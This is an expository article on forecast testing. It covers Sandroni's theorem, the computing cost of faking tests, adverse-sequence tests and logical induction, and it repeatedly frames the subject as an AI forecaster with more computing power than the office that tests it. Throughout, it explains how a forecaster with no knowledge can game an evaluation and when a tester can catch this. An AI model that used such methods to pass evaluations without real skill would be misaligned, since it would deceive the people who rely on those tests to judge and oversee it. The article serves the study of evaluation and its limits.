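# Testing a forecaster that has more computing power than its tester

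## What a forecast test is and why a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it

Forecast testing, a field between statistics and game theory, studies how to judge someone who states probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, when the judge does not know the true probabilities and sees only what happened. A single forecast can almost never be proved wrong, since a 70% chance is compatible with both rain and no rain. Only a long record can count against the forecaster, and a forecaster who knows how the judge will evaluate that record can tailor the forecasts to the test. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the field and describes it as "strategic hypothesis testing".

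Suppose an AI system issues a probability of rain for one town every evening for three years. The town's weather office checks the record with a short program on an ordinary computer, while the system runs in a data centre and uses algorithms that nobody in the office could have written. The record passes. The system may know something about the weather, or it may know nothing and have used the checking program alone to work out forecasts that would pass whatever the weather turned out to be. For a very wide class of tests, such faking is always possible in principle, but whether it is possible in practice depends on how much computing it takes. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) presents tests for which it takes an enormous amount. Those tests protect an office whose forecaster is a person with a laptop, but they may not protect one whose forecaster has far more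 computing power than the office does.

### Forecasters and tests

Each day it either rains (1) or stays dry (0). Before each day, the forecaster, who has seen the weather on all earlier days, announces a probability of rain. *Nature* is the unknown random process that produces the weather. Nobody assumes anything about this process. It may be a fair coin toss, follow the seasons, or depend on the whole past in a complicated way. An *informed forecaster* knows nature's probability of rain each day, given the past, and reports it. A *faker* knows the test but nothing about nature, and chooses forecasts to pass the test.

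A *test* is a rule that turns a record of forecasts and outcomes into pass or fail. A *finite test* produces its result after a number of days fixed in advance. Testers want a test to pass the truth and not be fakeable. A test *passes the truth* if, whatever nature is, an informed forecaster passes with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk of failing an honest expert that the tester will accept, say 5%. A test is *fakeable* if some faker passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes. This probability comes entirely from the faker's own random choices, because the sequence can be anything. Other writers call such tests "manipulable", or say that a forecaster can "ignorantly pass" them.

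### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

The best-known test checks *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Take all the days on which the forecast was 70% and see whether it rained on about 70% of them, then do the same for every other forecast. To get a single number, let n(d) be the number of days with forecast d, out of T days altogether, and let r(d) be the share of those n(d) days on which it rained. The calibration score is the average distance between the two, weighted by use:

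K = Σ (n(d)/T) · |r(d) − d|, summed over all forecasts d.

A score near zero means good calibration. The table adapts a small example from Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Score K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain | |
| Forecaster A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Forecaster B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
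| Forecaster C | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.1 |

Forecaster A gets a perfect calibration score without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one, while C, who can tell them apart every time, gets the worst score. So calibration is a weak standard, and it is not very surprising that a forecaster can meet it without knowing much.

It is easiest to see how little a faker needs in an even weaker test, which Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) use as a warm-up in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*. The tester compares the average forecast with the overall share of rainy days and fails the forecaster if the two differ by more than some tolerance. With 1,000 days and a tolerance of ten percentage points, an informed forecaster fails with probability at most 2.5% (by Chebyshev's inequality). A faker can pass by keeping a running total of forecasts minus outcomes and forecasting 50%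 when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative and 0% when it is positive. After the first day, the total is always +0.5 or −0.5, whatever the weather. After 1,000 days, the average forecast is therefore within 0.05 percentage points of the frequency of rain. The forecasts are worthless for predicting the weather, and from the second day on they are all 0% or 100%.

A calibration test would catch that faker, and any faker who follows a fixed rule will fail it on some sequence of weather. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give the example of a sequence in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. All the days with low forecasts are then wet and the rest are dry, so the score is at least 0.5. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may choose each forecast partly at random can bring stated and observed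 frequencies as close together as desired on any data, so a faker who randomises can pass.

For yes/no events such as rain, the trick is simple enough to do by hand. The faker forecasts only in multiples of 10% and tracks the past error of each forecast, which is the frequency of rain on the days it was given minus the forecast itself. This error cannot be negative at 0% or positive at 100%, so it must change sign between two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose it has rained on 66% of the 60% days (an error of +6 points) and on 67% of the 70% days (an error of −3 points). The faker then announces 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3, so that the errors, weighted by these probabilities, cancel. Rain would worsen the record at 60% and improve the record at 70%, and a dry day would do the reverse. Either way, the expected effects offset each other, apart from a small remainder that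 shrinks as the forecasts get closer together.

Foster and Hart call this forecast-hedging. They add that "backcasting" would be a better word than forecasting, because the method only repairs the past record and makes no prediction about tomorrow. The guarantee holds only if the day's weather does not respond to the number the dice produced. If the outcome can react to the announced forecast, as a market price might, it could again rain whenever the forecast is low.

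A tester might respond by also checking calibration on odd days only, on days that follow rain, or on days that follow two dry ones. This catches forecaster A in the table at once. But Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that, for any countable list of such checks, some randomised faker eventually satisfies them all. The list can include every check that a computer program could carry out.

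### Sandroni's theorem

Perhaps calibration is just the wrong idea, and a cleverer test would do better. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that no finite test can, so long as it passes the truth. In the terms above:

**Theorem.** If a finite test passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, then there is a randomised forecasting strategy that uses no knowledge of nature and passes the test with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

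The reason is easy to see in a test that lasts one day. Suppose the test fails anyone who forecasts rain with probability p and then sees rain. If p is the true probability, an informed forecaster fails with probability p, so p can be at most ε, the highest probability with which the test may fail an informed forecaster. By the same argument, the test can fail the forecast p on a dry day only if 1 − p is at most ε. So if ε is below one half, a faker who says 50% passes whether or not it rains.

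Over many days no single forecast is safe in this way, so the proof uses a game between the faker and nature. Nature picks a sequence of outcomes and the faker picks a forecasting rule. The faker scores 1 if the record passes and 0 if it fails, and nature tries to minimize this score. The game deals with all sequences at once, because a strategy that does well against an opponent who can pick any sequence does well on each of them.

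Suppose first that nature must commit to a strategy, possibly a random one, and that the faker sees the strategy but not the sequence it will produce. A random strategy for picking sequences is a probability distribution over sequences, so it is a random process. The faker can use it to compute and announce the chance of rain on each day given the days before, as an informed forecaster would. Since the test passes the truth, the faker wins with probability at least 1 − ε.

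A real faker does not see nature's strategy, so the argument needs the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player games with finitely many strategies and directly opposed interests. If you have a reply to each of your opponent's random strategies that wins with at least some fixed probability, the theorem says that you also have a single random strategy that wins with at least that probability against all of them. This does not follow from logic alone. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives the example that every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. The step is valid here because players may randomise. In matching pennies, an opponent can beat any fixed choice of heads or tails, but a coin flip wins half the time against any opponent.

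Applied to the forecasting game with v = 1 − ε, this result implies that one random forecasting strategy passes with probability at least 1 − ε against every strategy of nature's, including those that put all their weight on a single sequence. The test is therefore fakeable by definition. One technicality remains, because a forecast can be any number between 0 and 1, which makes the faker's set of strategies infinite. Sandroni handles this with a more general minimax theorem by Ky Fan. Olszewski and Sandroni restrict the faker to a suitably fine finite set of forecasts each day, which reduces the passing probability by an amount that can be made as small as one likes.

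The argument depends on requiring the test to pass anyone who reports the true process. The tester adopts this requirement to be fair to honest experts who may turn out to be right about anything. But any mixture of random processes is also a random process, so the test must pass someone who reports the mixture when that is the true process. Foster and Vohra argue that nature gains no extra power from randomising, because if it had a mixed strategy that no forecaster could beat, someone who learned that strategy could use it to forecast.

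Hart calculates how long a record calibration requires. A forecaster who sees nature's strategy rounds any true chance of rain between 65% and 75% to 70%. Over enough such days, the frequency of rain will be within 5 percentage points of the true chances, and so within 10 points of the forecast. By the minimax theorem, a forecaster who can't see the strategy can be just as accurate. In general, N³ days are enough for an expected calibration score of at most 1/N. A score of 0.1 takes 1,000 days, which is less than the three years in the rain example, but a score of 0.01 takes a million days (about 2,700 years).

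The theorem proves that a passing strategy exists, but it gives no method for finding one and no limit on the computing this would take. Hart says so of his own proof, and Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, say it of the whole family of minimax proofs that includes Sandroni's. Others have found methods for calibration, such as the hedging method above, but for an arbitrary test the only option may be to solve the game directly, and the game is huge. Foster and Vohra count the faker's pure strategies, each of which is a rule that specifies a forecast after every possible history. With ten days and eleven possible forecasts, there are 1,023 histories and so 11 to the power 1,023 rules, a number with more than a thousand digits. An algorithm may not need to examine them all, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such an algorithm exists.

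### Longer, secret and stricter tests

More data does not help the tester. Olszewski and Sandroni extend the result to tests with no deadline, which may reject at any point in an endless record but can use only the outcomes and forecasts up to that point. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, extends it to tests that use the entire infinite record, except for some whose construction needs the axiom of choice. The tester can do better if the forecaster has to hand over a complete theory at the start, with forecasts for every future that might occur. For that case, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that the true theory passes and that no faker can be sure of passing.

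A tester who can keep secret how the test is chosen has some protection, though less against a forecaster who is good at guessing what testers do. If the tester draws the test at random from a known collection and the faker knows the odds of the draw, the faker is facing a mixture of tests. A mixture of tests that pass the truth also passes the truth, so the theorem still applies. If the faker doesn't know the odds, this argument fails. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single random strategy gives a faker any guaranteed chance against all the tests that pass the truth with probability one half.

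Making a test stricter with honest experts does not by itself prevent faking either. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) considers a tester who writes down a benchmark set of forecasts and passes a forecaster only if the observed sequence was more likely under the forecaster's probabilities than under the benchmark. This test can fail even an informed forecaster, who can only tie with the benchmark if it happens to be exactly right. Yet it is still easy to fake. The faker picks one possible sequence at random and announces the benchmark, adjusted to give that sequence zero probability. The excluded sequence's probability is spread over all the others, so each of them is more likely under the faker's forecasts than under the benchmark. The faker fails only if the excluded sequence occurs, which has a chance of less than one in a million with twenty yes/no outcomes.

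### What "not fakeable" guarantees

The theorem does not apply to some tests, either because they give up one of its premises or because they rely on limits to the faker's computing power. These tests are called nonmanipulable. In the definition that Pomatto uses, this means that for every strategy a faker might adopt, there is at least one process on which that strategy passes with probability no more than ε. This guarantee is weaker than the name suggests, because the process can be different for each faker and need not be the one that produces the actual weather.

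A test that passes every forecaster who announces the true probabilities cannot guarantee that a faker fails on every process. For any faker who follows a fixed rule, there is a process whose true probabilities are exactly the numbers the rule produces. On that process, the faker and an informed forecaster announce the same probabilities, so no test can distinguish them. For example, a faker who always announces a 50% chance of rain has to pass if the true chance is in fact 50% every day. So when a system passes a nonmanipulable test, the tester may infer that either the system is informed or the actual process was not one on which it would have failed, but cannot tell which from the test alone.

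Pomatto explains the guarantee's usefulness in terms of incentives. Suppose a forecaster gains 1 by passing, loses 1 by failing and gets 0 for staying away, with ε at 5%. A faker who judges each strategy by the worst process that could occur expects at best 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 and stays away, while an informed forecaster takes the test. This separates the two very well, but only by deterring fakers who think about the worst case. A faker who believes that the bad processes are unlikely will take the test and may well pass. And an AI system can't stay away from a test its developer enters it for, so the deterrent would have to work on the developer.

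### The computational terms

Complexity theory measures an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length n of its input, such as the number of days in a record or digits in a number. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time stays below a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists usually treat such algorithms as feasible. At n = 1,000, n³ is a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds, while 2ⁿ is a number with 302 digits. If a problem can't be solved in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, a thousand times more computing power raises the largest solvable n by only about ten. Polynomial time is a rough criterion for feasibility, because an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless, and an exponential one can be practical when n is small.

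*NP* is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a given number has a factor between 2 and 1,000,000. Finding the factor may take a long search, but checking a proposed one takes a single division. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it.

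*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One example is deciding whether the player to move can force a win in a board game that ends within n moves. A program can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, but the number of lines grows exponentially with n. PSPACE contains all of NP, since a program can also reuse memory while trying every possible short proof one at a time. A problem is *PSPACE-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in PSPACE. Here too, it is very widely believed but unproven that no such algorithm exists.

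A *hardness assumption* is an unproven claim, which people rely on anyway, that no feasible algorithm solves a given problem. The standard example is splitting a large number into its prime factors, and Fortnow and Vohra point out that many commercial encryption schemes depend on its difficulty. Encryption requires typical instances of the problem to be hard, not just some instances. The evidence for a hardness assumption is mostly that many capable people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. But the assumption also covers algorithms that nobody has found yet, and a tester relies on that part of it when the forecaster has better algorithms than any the tester knows of.

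## How much computing it takes to fake a test

Sandroni's theorem shows that a faker can pass any finite test that passes a forecaster who knows the truth, but it doesn't show how. Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, prove that a computer can find a faking strategy for any finite test that a computer can carry out. They narrow the faker's options to a finite list of strategies, at least one of which works. A program can then find one that works by trying each strategy on every possible sequence of outcomes.

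This proves that the search ends, but searching through whole strategies is very slow. The ten-day game from the last section, with eleven possible forecasts, has 11¹⁰²³ forecasting rules. If a history is a list of the forecasts made and the outcomes that followed, the game has only 22¹⁰ histories, about 27 trillion, which a desktop computer can get through in a few hours.

### Solving the game from the last day

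To work with histories, the faker reasons backward from the end of the record, as one might solve a short board game. It first limits its forecasts to a grid, such as multiples of 1%, and draws a tree that branches each day by forecast and by weather. Each path from the root to a tip is one possible record. The faker runs the test on each complete record and labels its tip 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

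The faker then works backward one day at a time, solving a small game against the weather at each point. Suppose it has already calculated that forecasting a 30% chance of rain today would leave a 60% chance of passing if it rains and a 90% chance if it stays dry. Forecasting 60% would leave a 100% chance if it rains and a 70% chance if it stays dry. Forecasting 30% therefore guarantees only a 60% chance of passing, and forecasting 60% guarantees only 70%. Choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees 80%, which is the average of 60% and 100% if it rains and of 90% and 70% if it stays dry. If no other forecast does better, 80% is the value of this position, and the faker uses it when it solves the day before.

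In symbols, let V(h) be the best chance of passing that the faker can guarantee after history h, and let σ(p) be the probability with which it announces forecast p. Then

V(h) = max over σ of min{ Σ σ(p)·V(h, p, rain), Σ σ(p)·V(h, p, dry) }.

With only two outcomes, the faker never needs to mix more than two forecasts. At the root, V is at least 1 − ε − δ, where 1 − ε comes from the minimax argument behind Sandroni's theorem and δ is a small loss from using a grid. The guarantee also holds if the weather depends on earlier forecasts, because in each small game nature chooses the day's weather after seeing the whole record, but not the day's random draw.

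The size of the tree depends on how fine the grid has to be. Suppose an informed forecaster rounds nature's probabilities to the grid. The rounded numbers are the true probabilities of a slightly different process, so if that process generated the outcomes, the test would have to pass the forecaster with probability at least 1 − ε. If no set of outcomes differs in probability by more than δ between the two processes, the forecaster passes on the real one with probability at least 1 − ε − δ.

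Hu and Shmaya's grid lemma gives the number of forecasts this requires. They halve the permitted rounding error every period, so the total error stays bounded however long the record gets. With δ = 0.05, that takes about 21 million forecasts by the twentieth period. A faker who knows the deadline can instead divide the error evenly across the periods, which takes far fewer forecasts.

### The cost of twenty outcomes

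For a test with 20 yes/no outcomes and δ = 0.05, each period may contribute an error of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. A grid with steps of 1/800 is fine enough by Hu and Shmaya's bound, and it contains 801 forecasts. Each forecast can be followed by either outcome, so every position has 1,602 branches, and the tree has 1,602²⁰ complete histories, or about 10⁶⁴.

Suppose a computing cluster performs 10²² operations a second, as a million chips would at 10¹⁶ each, and needs only one operation per history. A thousandfold error in this assumed speed would change the length of record the cluster can handle by only about one period. The table gives the time needed for records of different lengths, with the grid adjusted to each length.

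| Periods | Forecasts in grid | Histories | Time at 10²² operations a second | Time with a million times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 401 | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 4 months | 11 seconds |
| 11 | 441 | 2.5 × 10³² | 800 years | 7 hours |
| 12 | 481 | 6.3 × 10³⁵ | 2 million years | 2 years |
| 20 | 801 | 1.2 × 10⁶⁴ | 4 × 10³⁴ years | 4 × 10²⁸ years |

In a year, the cluster can fake a test of ten periods. With a million times more computing power, it can fake eleven, or twelve if it runs for two years. For the three-year rain record, the number of histories has more than 5,000 digits, and no plausible hardware would be enough.

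These figures are for one method, and a faker can improve on it somewhat. A more careful rounding argument shows that 201 forecasts are enough for the 20-period test, which leaves about 10⁵² histories. The faker could also improvise at first, since the remaining tree shrinks by a factor of 1,602 each period. With nine periods left, the cluster could solve the rest of the game exactly in about 80 days. But by then the record may already be so bad that even perfect play has little chance of passing.

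The forecaster could also estimate the values from a sample of histories instead of computing them all. It would then no longer be guaranteed to pass the test on every possible sequence, but it might well pass on the sequence that actually occurs, especially if nature is simple.

The tester can't use a completely arbitrary test either, because that would require a table with a separate result for each of 10⁶⁴ records, which is too large to write down or search. Any usable test is a fairly short program, and the tester needs one that doesn't give the faker a shortcut.

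### Why the faker needs little memory

The search takes a very long time but uses very little memory. The following derivation is this reference's own and builds on Hu and Shmaya's grid lemma. Suppose a finite test runs in polynomial time and passes the truth with probability 1 − ε. The claim is that some faker then passes the test with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence, using memory polynomial in the number of periods n and in 1/δ.

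Half of δ is reserved for the grid of forecasts. Divided evenly over n periods, it allows steps of δ/(4n), so the grid has about 4n/δ forecasts. The faker explores the tree one path at a time. At each level of the current path, it stores the values of finished branches until it has solved that level's small game, then keeps only the result. It therefore never holds more than n lists of values, each with two entries per forecast. Running the test at the end of a path takes polynomial time and therefore polynomial memory, which the faker can reuse for the next path.

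The exact values of the small games are fractions that can get much longer at each level, until writing them down takes exponential space. So the faker rounds every value down to a multiple of δ/(2n). The value of a small game never changes by more than the largest change in its entries, so n successive roundings change the final value by at most δ/2, the other half of δ.

Once the real record begins, the faker redoes the calculation each day from the current history, draws a forecast from the best mixture and announces it. Whatever the weather does, the expected value of the next position is at least the stored value of the current position. The chance of passing is therefore at least the stored value at the root, which is at least 1 − ε − δ.

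With 20 periods and 801 forecasts, the faker stores at most 32,040 values at a time, or about a quarter of a megabyte. The calculation would fit in the memory of a computer from the 1980s, but it would take the imagined cluster 4 × 10³⁴ years to finish.

The faker needs only polynomial memory, so each value it computes is the answer to a problem in PSPACE. A fast algorithm for PSPACE problems would therefore give every polynomial-time finite test a fast faker. This upper limit can't be lowered in general, because faking Fortnow and Vohra's hardest test requires solving PSPACE-hard problems.

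The derivation also qualifies a remark by Foster and Vohra, who take the hardness results to suggest that Sandroni's faker needs at least exponential time. That is likely for some tests, but nobody can prove it yet because nobody has ruled out a fast algorithm for PSPACE.

### When a short summary replaces the record

Many tests use only a small part of the record. For example, the test that compares the average forecast with the overall share of rainy days needs only the running total of forecasts minus outcomes. If two histories have the same total on the same day, the same later forecasts and outcomes will lead to the same test result, so the faker can treat the two histories as one position.

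With 20 periods and the 801-forecast grid, the total is a multiple of 1/800 between −20 and 20, so it has 32,001 possible values. The faker has to consider at most 20 × 32,001 × 1,602 cases, or about a billion. The same backwards method therefore now takes a laptop a few seconds.

Merging isn't always enough. A calibration test with eleven possible forecasts can be summarized by 22 counts, the wet and dry days for each forecast, but over 1,000 days these counts can take about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations, far too many to solve exactly. Fakers for calibration tests, such as the hedging method, avoid this problem by using only the current counts, without computing the value of any position. This works because each day only slightly changes the errors that make up the score.

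Hu and Shmaya give an example in which the faker needs to track just two numbers. Their test gives a penalty point whenever the forecast was on the wrong side of 50% and a credit point otherwise. It fails the forecaster if, after some minimum number of periods, penalties exceed credits by more than a set amount per period. The faker always announces either a 25% or a 75% chance of rain. It tracks R₀, the excess of dry days over wet days among its 75% forecasts, and R₁, the excess of wet days over dry days among its 25% forecasts, counting either as zero if negative. It then announces 25% with probability R₀/(R₀ + R₁) and 75% otherwise (or always 75% when R₀ is zero).

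Suppose R₀ is 4 and R₁ is 2, so the faker announces 25% with probability 2/3. If it rains, R₁ rises by one with probability 2/3 and R₀ falls by one with probability 1/3. Multiplying each expected change by the current value of R₁ or R₀ gives 2 × 2/3 and −4 × 1/3, which add up to zero. On a dry day the signs reverse and the sum is still zero, so the expected value of R₀² + R₁² grows by at most one per day. After n days, the expected excess of penalties per day is at most √(2/n), which is about 0.045 after 1,000 days and 0.014 after 10,000. Each day the faker does a couple of additions, a division and a random draw.

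Hu and Shmaya note that for every calibration test in the literature, someone has found a faker that runs in polynomial time. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, survey defensive forecasting, a general method for building such forecasters that Vovk, Takemura and Shafer first proposed. The method derives each prediction from past mistakes. Perdomo and Recht apply it to several kinds of calibration, to removing bias, to combining expert advice, and to conformal prediction (which gives a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated frequency). They aim for honest prediction with provable guarantees, but a faker could use the same method. Someone who can state clearly how a forecast will be evaluated can often derive a simple algorithm that does well on that evaluation.

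The method is easiest to see with a gambler who bets on whether it will rain and whose stake varies continuously with the announced probability. If the gambler would bet on rain at a probability of 0 and against it at 1, the stake must be zero at some probability in between. At that probability the gambler wins nothing whether or not it rains, and halving the interval twenty times finds it to within a millionth. If there is no such crossing, announcing one of the endpoints, 0 or 1, keeps the gambler from winning. The forecaster doesn't need to randomise, because a continuous stake cannot switch from betting on rain to betting against it without passing through zero.

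Fakers like these need so little computing power that having more would barely help them. They are limited mainly by the length of the record. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) points out that when an adversary picks the outcomes, no method can in general keep the total calibration error after T periods to the order of √T, although forecasters can achieve that rate for some weaker criteria. More computing power would not make that rate achievable for calibration error.

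### A forecaster that no efficient bettor can exploit

A forecaster can also face an endless list of gamblers at once, and then it needs enormous computation even though each gambler needs little. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues constructed such a forecaster for mathematical statements in *Logical Induction* (2016). Its probability for each statement is the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process lists theorems over time. A forecaster is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited loss.

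On day n, the algorithm takes the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders, including those whose running time is a very high power of n. It cuts each trader's bets so that none can lose more than a fixed budget, then combines them into one trader that gives less weight to those further down the list. It searches for prices by brute force, trying one list of fractions after another until the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, since the bets vary continuously with the prices. Over all days, the combined trader gains less than a dollar. If any trader on the list could make unlimited profits, the combined trader could too, so none of them can.

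The step that sets the prices resembles a faker in that it uses no knowledge of which statements are true. The forecasts still have value because the prices must withstand every trader on the list, including some who buy theorems whenever they are cheap and others who exploit any pattern that a polynomial-time program can find. In the long run, a logical inductor gives high probabilities to provable statements, often well before the proof appears. If the far digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one of them is a 7. A forecaster can pass a single known test without learning anything, but to withstand every efficient test it has to learn whatever those tests could detect.

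This protection takes a lot of computation. Because the list contains traders with every polynomial running time, the inductor's own running time eventually exceeds every fixed polynomial. Garrabrant and colleagues give no overall figure because the running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also prove that no computable function can predict how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a provable statement.

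The guarantee implies little about any finite record. Given the weights in the construction, the trader in thirtieth place could turn a budget of $1 into about $6 billion before reaching the proof's limit on its winnings. A logical inductor could therefore make very bad forecasts in a test that ends after 1,000 statements.

The logical inductor can use its extra computation because its opponents come in a list that it can simulate, and because it has unlimited time to recover from losses. Against a finite test with no shortcut, a million times more computing power lets a forecaster fake one or two more periods, and against a calibration test the extra power is unnecessary. So a tester facing a more powerful forecaster should worry more about the forecaster's ability to find structure in the test than about its hardware. If the forecaster discovers that a running total contains everything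 the test uses, it can fake 20 periods in a billion steps instead of 10⁶⁴, and the tester may never find out. A long and complicated testing program doesn't protect against this, because it may be simpler than it looks. The tester needs a reason to believe that no shortcut exists, such as a proof that any shortcut would also solve a problem that many capable people have tried and failed to solve.

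## Can a slower tester catch a faster forecaster by simulating it?

In the first test in Fortnow and Vohra's paper, the tester runs the forecaster's own program and works out a stretch of weather on which it would do badly. The program can't fake this test. Unlike the paper's better-known tests, which rely on problems that nobody can solve quickly, this one needs no unproven assumption about what is hard to compute. But the tester has to do at least as much computing as the forecaster, and in the weather office example the forecaster has more computing power.

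### A sequence built against one forecaster

If a forecaster's program uses no randomness, the tester can run it for day 1 and write down whichever outcome, rain or dry, the program gave the lower probability. The tester then gives the program that outcome as if it had happened, runs the program for day 2, and continues in the same way. The result is an *adverse sequence*. The forecaster gives each outcome in it a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the whole n-day sequence at most 1/2ⁿ. The table shows this for a program that forecasts a 50% chance of rain on the first day, 70% after a wet day and 40% after a dry one.

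| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 50% | 70% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Outcome in the adverse sequence | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain |
| Probability given to that outcome | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The five probabilities multiply to 0.0072, or 0.72%.

The tester passes every forecaster unless the actual weather exactly matches the adverse sequence. If it does, the tester multiplies the probabilities the forecaster gave each day's outcome, and fails the forecaster if the product is below ε. With ε at 5%, the program in the table fails if the weather alternates for five days, starting with rain.

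An informed forecaster still passes with high probability. If the true probability of the adverse sequence is at least 5%, so is the forecaster's product. If the true probability is lower, the sequence occurs less than 5% of the time. When a forecaster randomises, Fortnow and Vohra have the tester choose the outcome that the forecaster is most likely to rate below 50%.

The method also extends to a list of forecasters. Each day the tester consults one of them, in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and writes down the outcome that forecaster rated less likely. Every forecaster gets as many turns as needed, so all of them eventually fail if the weather follows the resulting sequence. If the list contains every program that runs within some time limit, every faker within that limit will fail the test. The wait may be long. At 5%, the first forecaster has had the five turns it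 needs by day 11, but the thousandth doesn't get its fifth until day 504,506, almost 1,400 years later.

To build the sequence, the tester has to run the forecasters' programs. In Fortnow and Vohra's theorem, a forecaster that takes t(n) steps faces a test that takes p(n)·t(n) steps, where p is a polynomial. They call the result unsurprising. Suppose the cluster from the last section, which performs 10²² operations a second, spends an hour on each evening's forecast. The office's computer, at 10¹⁰ operations a second, would need 114 million years to reproduce one forecast. The developer could offer to run the program on made-up weather for the office, but the office would have to trust that the program behaves the same way in the real test.

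A forecaster with more computing power can also simulate the tester. The adverse sequence depends only on the testing program, so a forecaster that can run this program can work out the sequence in advance and give it a probability of 1. The forecaster then passes if the sequence occurs, and every forecaster passes if it doesn't. The office's computer performs about 10¹⁸ operations in three years, and the cluster can repeat them in a ten-thousandth of a second.

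Even a tester with enough computing power would rarely catch a forecaster, because only one of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of n days can lead to a failure. If the weather were a series of fair coin tosses, the adverse sequence in an eleven-day test would come up on average once in 2,048 tests.

### One test against every program

Hu and Shmaya construct a single test that passes a forecaster who knows the true process and that no computer program can fake, however long it runs. More precisely, every forecasting strategy that a program can carry out fails on some process with probability above 1 − ε. The tester doesn't need to know which program the forecaster uses.

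The construction starts with a numbered list of all programs. Such a list is possible because each program is a finite string of symbols, and a single universal program can run any program on the list given its number. The tester builds an adverse sequence for each program. Each of these infinitely many sequences adds some risk of failing an informed forecaster, so the tester divides the total permitted risk ε among them. Program 0 gets half of it, program 1 gets a quarter, and program m gets ε/2ᵐ⁺¹. The test fails a forecaster if the weather begins with some program's adverse sequence and the forecaster gave that sequence a probability below that program's share. The shares add up to ε, so an informed forecaster fails with probability at most ε.

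A smaller share requires a longer sequence. Hu and Shmaya use m + 2k + 1 days, where k is large enough that 1/2ᵏ is below ε. With ε at 5%, k is 5 and the sequence has m + 11 days. This is long enough because the probabilities that program m gives to the 2ⁿ possible sequences of n days, each averaged over the program's own random draws, add up to 1. At least one sequence therefore has an average probability of at most 1/2ⁿ, and the tester uses that sequence. Since the probability program m gives it can't be negative, the chance that it reaches program m's share is at most 1/2ⁿ divided by the share, or about 2% here. So program m fails on its adverse sequence at least 98% of the time.

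The length of the record depends heavily on how the programs are numbered. If the shortest programs come first, a program of L bits has a number of around 2ᴸ, so a program of only 40 bits, or five characters, needs a record of about a trillion days. Dividing the risk according to program length allows a much shorter record. If each L-bit program gets ε/2²ᴸ, the total is still at most ε, and the record needs only 2L + 9 days. For a faker a thousand characters long, that is 16,009 days, or 44 years. If the tester already knows the forecaster's program, it can give that program the whole 5%, and nine days are enough.

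### Postponing the rejection

Some programs on the list never finish, so a tester that waited for each one before starting the next could wait forever. It can't skip all the ones that run forever, because no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop (the *halting problem*).

Hu and Shmaya let the test reject late. They pair every program with every possible number of steps and assign each pair its own day. On the day for program 7 and 5,000 steps, for example, the test spends up to 5,000 steps constructing program 7's adverse sequence. The forecaster fails if the construction finishes, the record began with that sequence, and the forecaster gave the sequence too low a probability. Otherwise the test continues. Any simulation that can finish gets enough steps on some day, so a forecaster that would fail without the step limits still fails eventually.

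Postponement can also make the test very fast, in the formal sense that it runs in linear time. After n outcomes, the slowed test applies the original test to each beginning of the record up to √n outcomes long, and gives each check at most √n steps, for a total of about n steps. Program m may be far slower than this, but its adverse sequence has a fixed length, so constructing it takes a fixed number of steps. In this sense a slow tester can catch a faster forecaster, because the limit of √n steps grows with the record until it is large enough for that construction.

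But the wait is very long. If constructing the adverse sequence takes 10¹² steps, √n must reach 10¹² before the test can reject, so the record must contain at least 10²⁴ outcomes. The table assumes an ordinary computer running 10¹⁰ steps a second and a record that grows by a million outcomes a second, far faster than weather records grow.

| Steps in the simulation | Time on an ordinary computer | Outcomes before rejection | Time at a million outcomes a second |
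|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.0001 seconds | 10¹² | 12 days |
| 10⁹ | 0.1 seconds | 10¹⁸ | 32,000 years |
| 10¹² | 100 seconds | 10²⁴ | 32 billion years |
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ (one forecast by the cluster) | 114 million years | 1.3 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10³⁷ years |

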